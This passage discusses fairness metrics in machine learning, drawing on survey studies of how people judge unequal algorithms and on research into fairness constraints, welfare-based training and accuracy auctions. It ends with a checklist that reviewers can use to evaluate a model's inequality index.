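The surveys also give little help in choosing α. Schokkaert and Tarroux describe a Finnish study that asked a representative sample whether to tax high earners to benefit low earners when part of the money would be lost in the transfer, and which of two wage distributions they preferred. In this family of welfare functions, the typical answer to the tax questions implied an α above 0.5, and the typical answer to the wage questions implied an α below −2. The second value can't be used with the standard scores, which require an α above 0. People also choose differently behind a veil of ignorance than they do as an impartial planner, which weakens the case for deriving α from the veil.

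A theorist may object that axioms shouldn't be decided by majority vote. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) criticizes studies of this kind for assuming that people are good judges of what is fair. But Schokkaert and Tarroux point out that a highly educated, well-paid professor may have biased intuitions too. They suggest that theorists treat other people's judgements as evidence they must either explain or give reasons to reject, and that researchers ask people again after explaining what their answers imply. This seems the right way to use the surveys, because the first answers include both considered disagreement and misunderstanding.

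### How people judge algorithms

Srivastava and colleagues asked people directly about algorithms, recruiting 100 online workers for a scenario about predicting crime and 100 for one about predicting skin cancer. Each participant saw up to 20 pairs of equally accurate algorithms and chose the more discriminatory one in each pair. For each pair, participants saw the true and predicted labels of ten imaginary people, whose race and gender were colour-coded. A program used the answers to select the next pair and to estimate which of four group fairness conditions best matched the participant's choices.

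Demographic parity, which ignores the true labels, matched 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario. No other condition matched more than 4%, and the program could not confidently classify the remaining participants. In a smaller test that displayed the group figures for all four conditions, demographic parity matched 17 of 20 participants for crime but only 9 of 20 for cancer.

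These results are stronger evidence against the benefit scores than against the axioms. To model each participant's answers, the researchers varied how they scored the predictions but always used the same inequality index, generalized entropy at α = 2, applied to the average benefits of groups. None of the four conditions measured how benefits differed among individuals, and words such as "discriminatory" encourage people to think about groups, so the study doesn't show whether people would accept an individual index. Some participants may also have ignored the true labels because predictions alone are easier to compare. The sample was younger and more liberal than the US population.

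In a separate survey, participants chose among three algorithms:

| Algorithm | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| 2 | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| 3 | 86% | 86% | 86% |

They gave more weight to accuracy, and less to equality, when the stakes were high, as with cancer rather than flu. Algorithm 3 is perfectly equal but worse than algorithm 1 for both women and men, so choosing it would be levelling down.

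### Do the constraints help anyone?

A constraint can have the same effect. Suppose a developer has three models for approving loans. The most accurate approves 60% of applicants from one group and 40% from another. The next approves 35% and 30%, and the least accurate approves 52% and 50%. If a regulator limits the gap to 10 percentage points, the developer will choose the second model, and both groups will receive fewer loans than under the first.

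Lily Hu and Yiling Chen analyse this problem in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*. They train a support vector machine under a limit on the association between a person's group and their distance from the decision boundary. They define a group's welfare as the share of its members who receive the favourable decision. As the limit tightens, the training loss rises over some ranges while nobody's decision changes. At certain points a decision changes, and sometimes one person loses a favourable decision while nobody gains one. On the Adult data, the welfare of women and men rose and fell irregularly as the limit changed. Always preferring the model with the tighter limit therefore violates the Pareto principle, under which a planner should not prefer an option that is worse for everyone concerned.

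Hu and Chen studied group parity, so their result doesn't automatically apply to an inequality ceiling. Under the standard scores at α = 2, one more wrongful refusal always raises the index, as long as somebody still has a positive benefit. A developer therefore can't meet a ceiling just by wrongly refusing more people. But the developer can often meet it by withdrawing undeserved favours, which lowers the index without benefiting anyone. If biased labels wrongly mark the people who lose those favours as undeserving, the ceiling harms people it should protect.

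Fallah and colleagues show that when a single linear model serves two groups, estimating it from limited data can also raise one group's error and lower the other's, even when the planner's overall loss barely increases. The trained model may then reflect a different trade-off between the groups from the one the planner chose. They recommend collecting similar numbers of observations from each group when the groups differ greatly and the planner can't learn about their features from other sources.

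Maximilian Kasy and Rediet Abebe raise a broader objection in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021). They argue that the leading definitions of fairness allow inequalities that "merit" seems to justify, cover only how people fare within the algorithm, and leave out differences within groups. An individual benefit index addresses the third criticism but not the first two. Suppose a lender has two applicants, one with wealth of 10 who will repay and one with wealth of 2 who won't. A perfect model lends only to the first, whose wealth rises to 14. Both applicants have a benefit of 1, so the benefit index is zero, but generalized entropy of wealth rises from 0.222 to 0.281.

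Kasy and Abebe therefore recommend examining an algorithm's causal effect on inequality in people's lives, and asking who has the power to choose its objective. We can't answer the second question with a benefit measure, since whoever controls the system may also choose the scores and the limit. Publishing those choices lets other people object, but doesn't give them a part in the decision.

Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, argue that developers should make social welfare a central aim of training. They point out that accuracy is already a welfare function, one in which everyone gains equally from a correct prediction and has the same weight. Fairness constraints can equalize benefits, but they don't measure how much benefit a system produces. In their example, a school uses a model to choose students for extra help with an exam. The most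 accurate model may not account for how much each student gains from passing, and some of the chosen students may not take part.

Rosenfeld and Xu's alternative maximizes the average of people's utilities, each multiplied by a weight that a social planner chooses. If the weights are equal, this is the plain average, which inequality doesn't affect. If the weights differ between people, the function violates anonymity. Maximizing welfare therefore still requires choosing axioms. Rosenfeld and Xu acknowledge that critics object to the subjectivity of welfare economics and to its comparisons of utility between people.

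*Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld, 2026) turns part of this proposal into a training method. The paper defines welfare as the average value that users receive from correct predictions and shows that maximizing accuracy can make welfare arbitrarily low. Suppose one user gains 1,000 from a correct prediction and 99 others gain 1 each. A model that is wrong only about the first user is 99% accurate but produces a total value of 99, while one that is right only about that user produces 1,000.

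Only the users know these values, and they have a reason to exaggerate them. The method therefore holds an auction during training, with payments that make honest bidding the best strategy. In experiments, often only a handful of users had to pay, and welfare could improve with little loss of accuracy. Because only correct predictions count, accepting everyone is no longer automatically optimal. But bids depend on what people can afford. A poor patient might bid less for a correct diagnosis than a rich one with the same need, so this method is easier to defend for shopping recommendations than for medical care.

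### Checks for a reviewer

1. Compute the index for accepting everyone, for refusing everyone and for reversing all the model's predictions. If any of these scores about as well as the model, don't treat a low index as evidence of fairness.
2. Match each wrongly refused person with the most similar accepted person, and ask the developer to explain the difference. Also ask how the developer learned the true labels of people whom earlier systems refused.
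3. Group people by their estimated chance of being deserving, and see how much of the index lies between these groups. Check whether the estimates are less reliable for some populations.
4. Show the people affected a few pairs of models without the index values, and ask which is more unfair. Explain what their answers imply, then ask again.
5. Compare the constrained model with the unconstrained one person by person. In each population group, count the deserving and undeserving people who gained or lost a favourable decision, and question any limit under which nobody gains.
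6. Check how many labelled cases each group has, and retrain the model on resampled data to see whose error rates change most.
7. Find out who chose the benefit scores, the loss and the limit, and whether the people judged by the system can challenge those choices.
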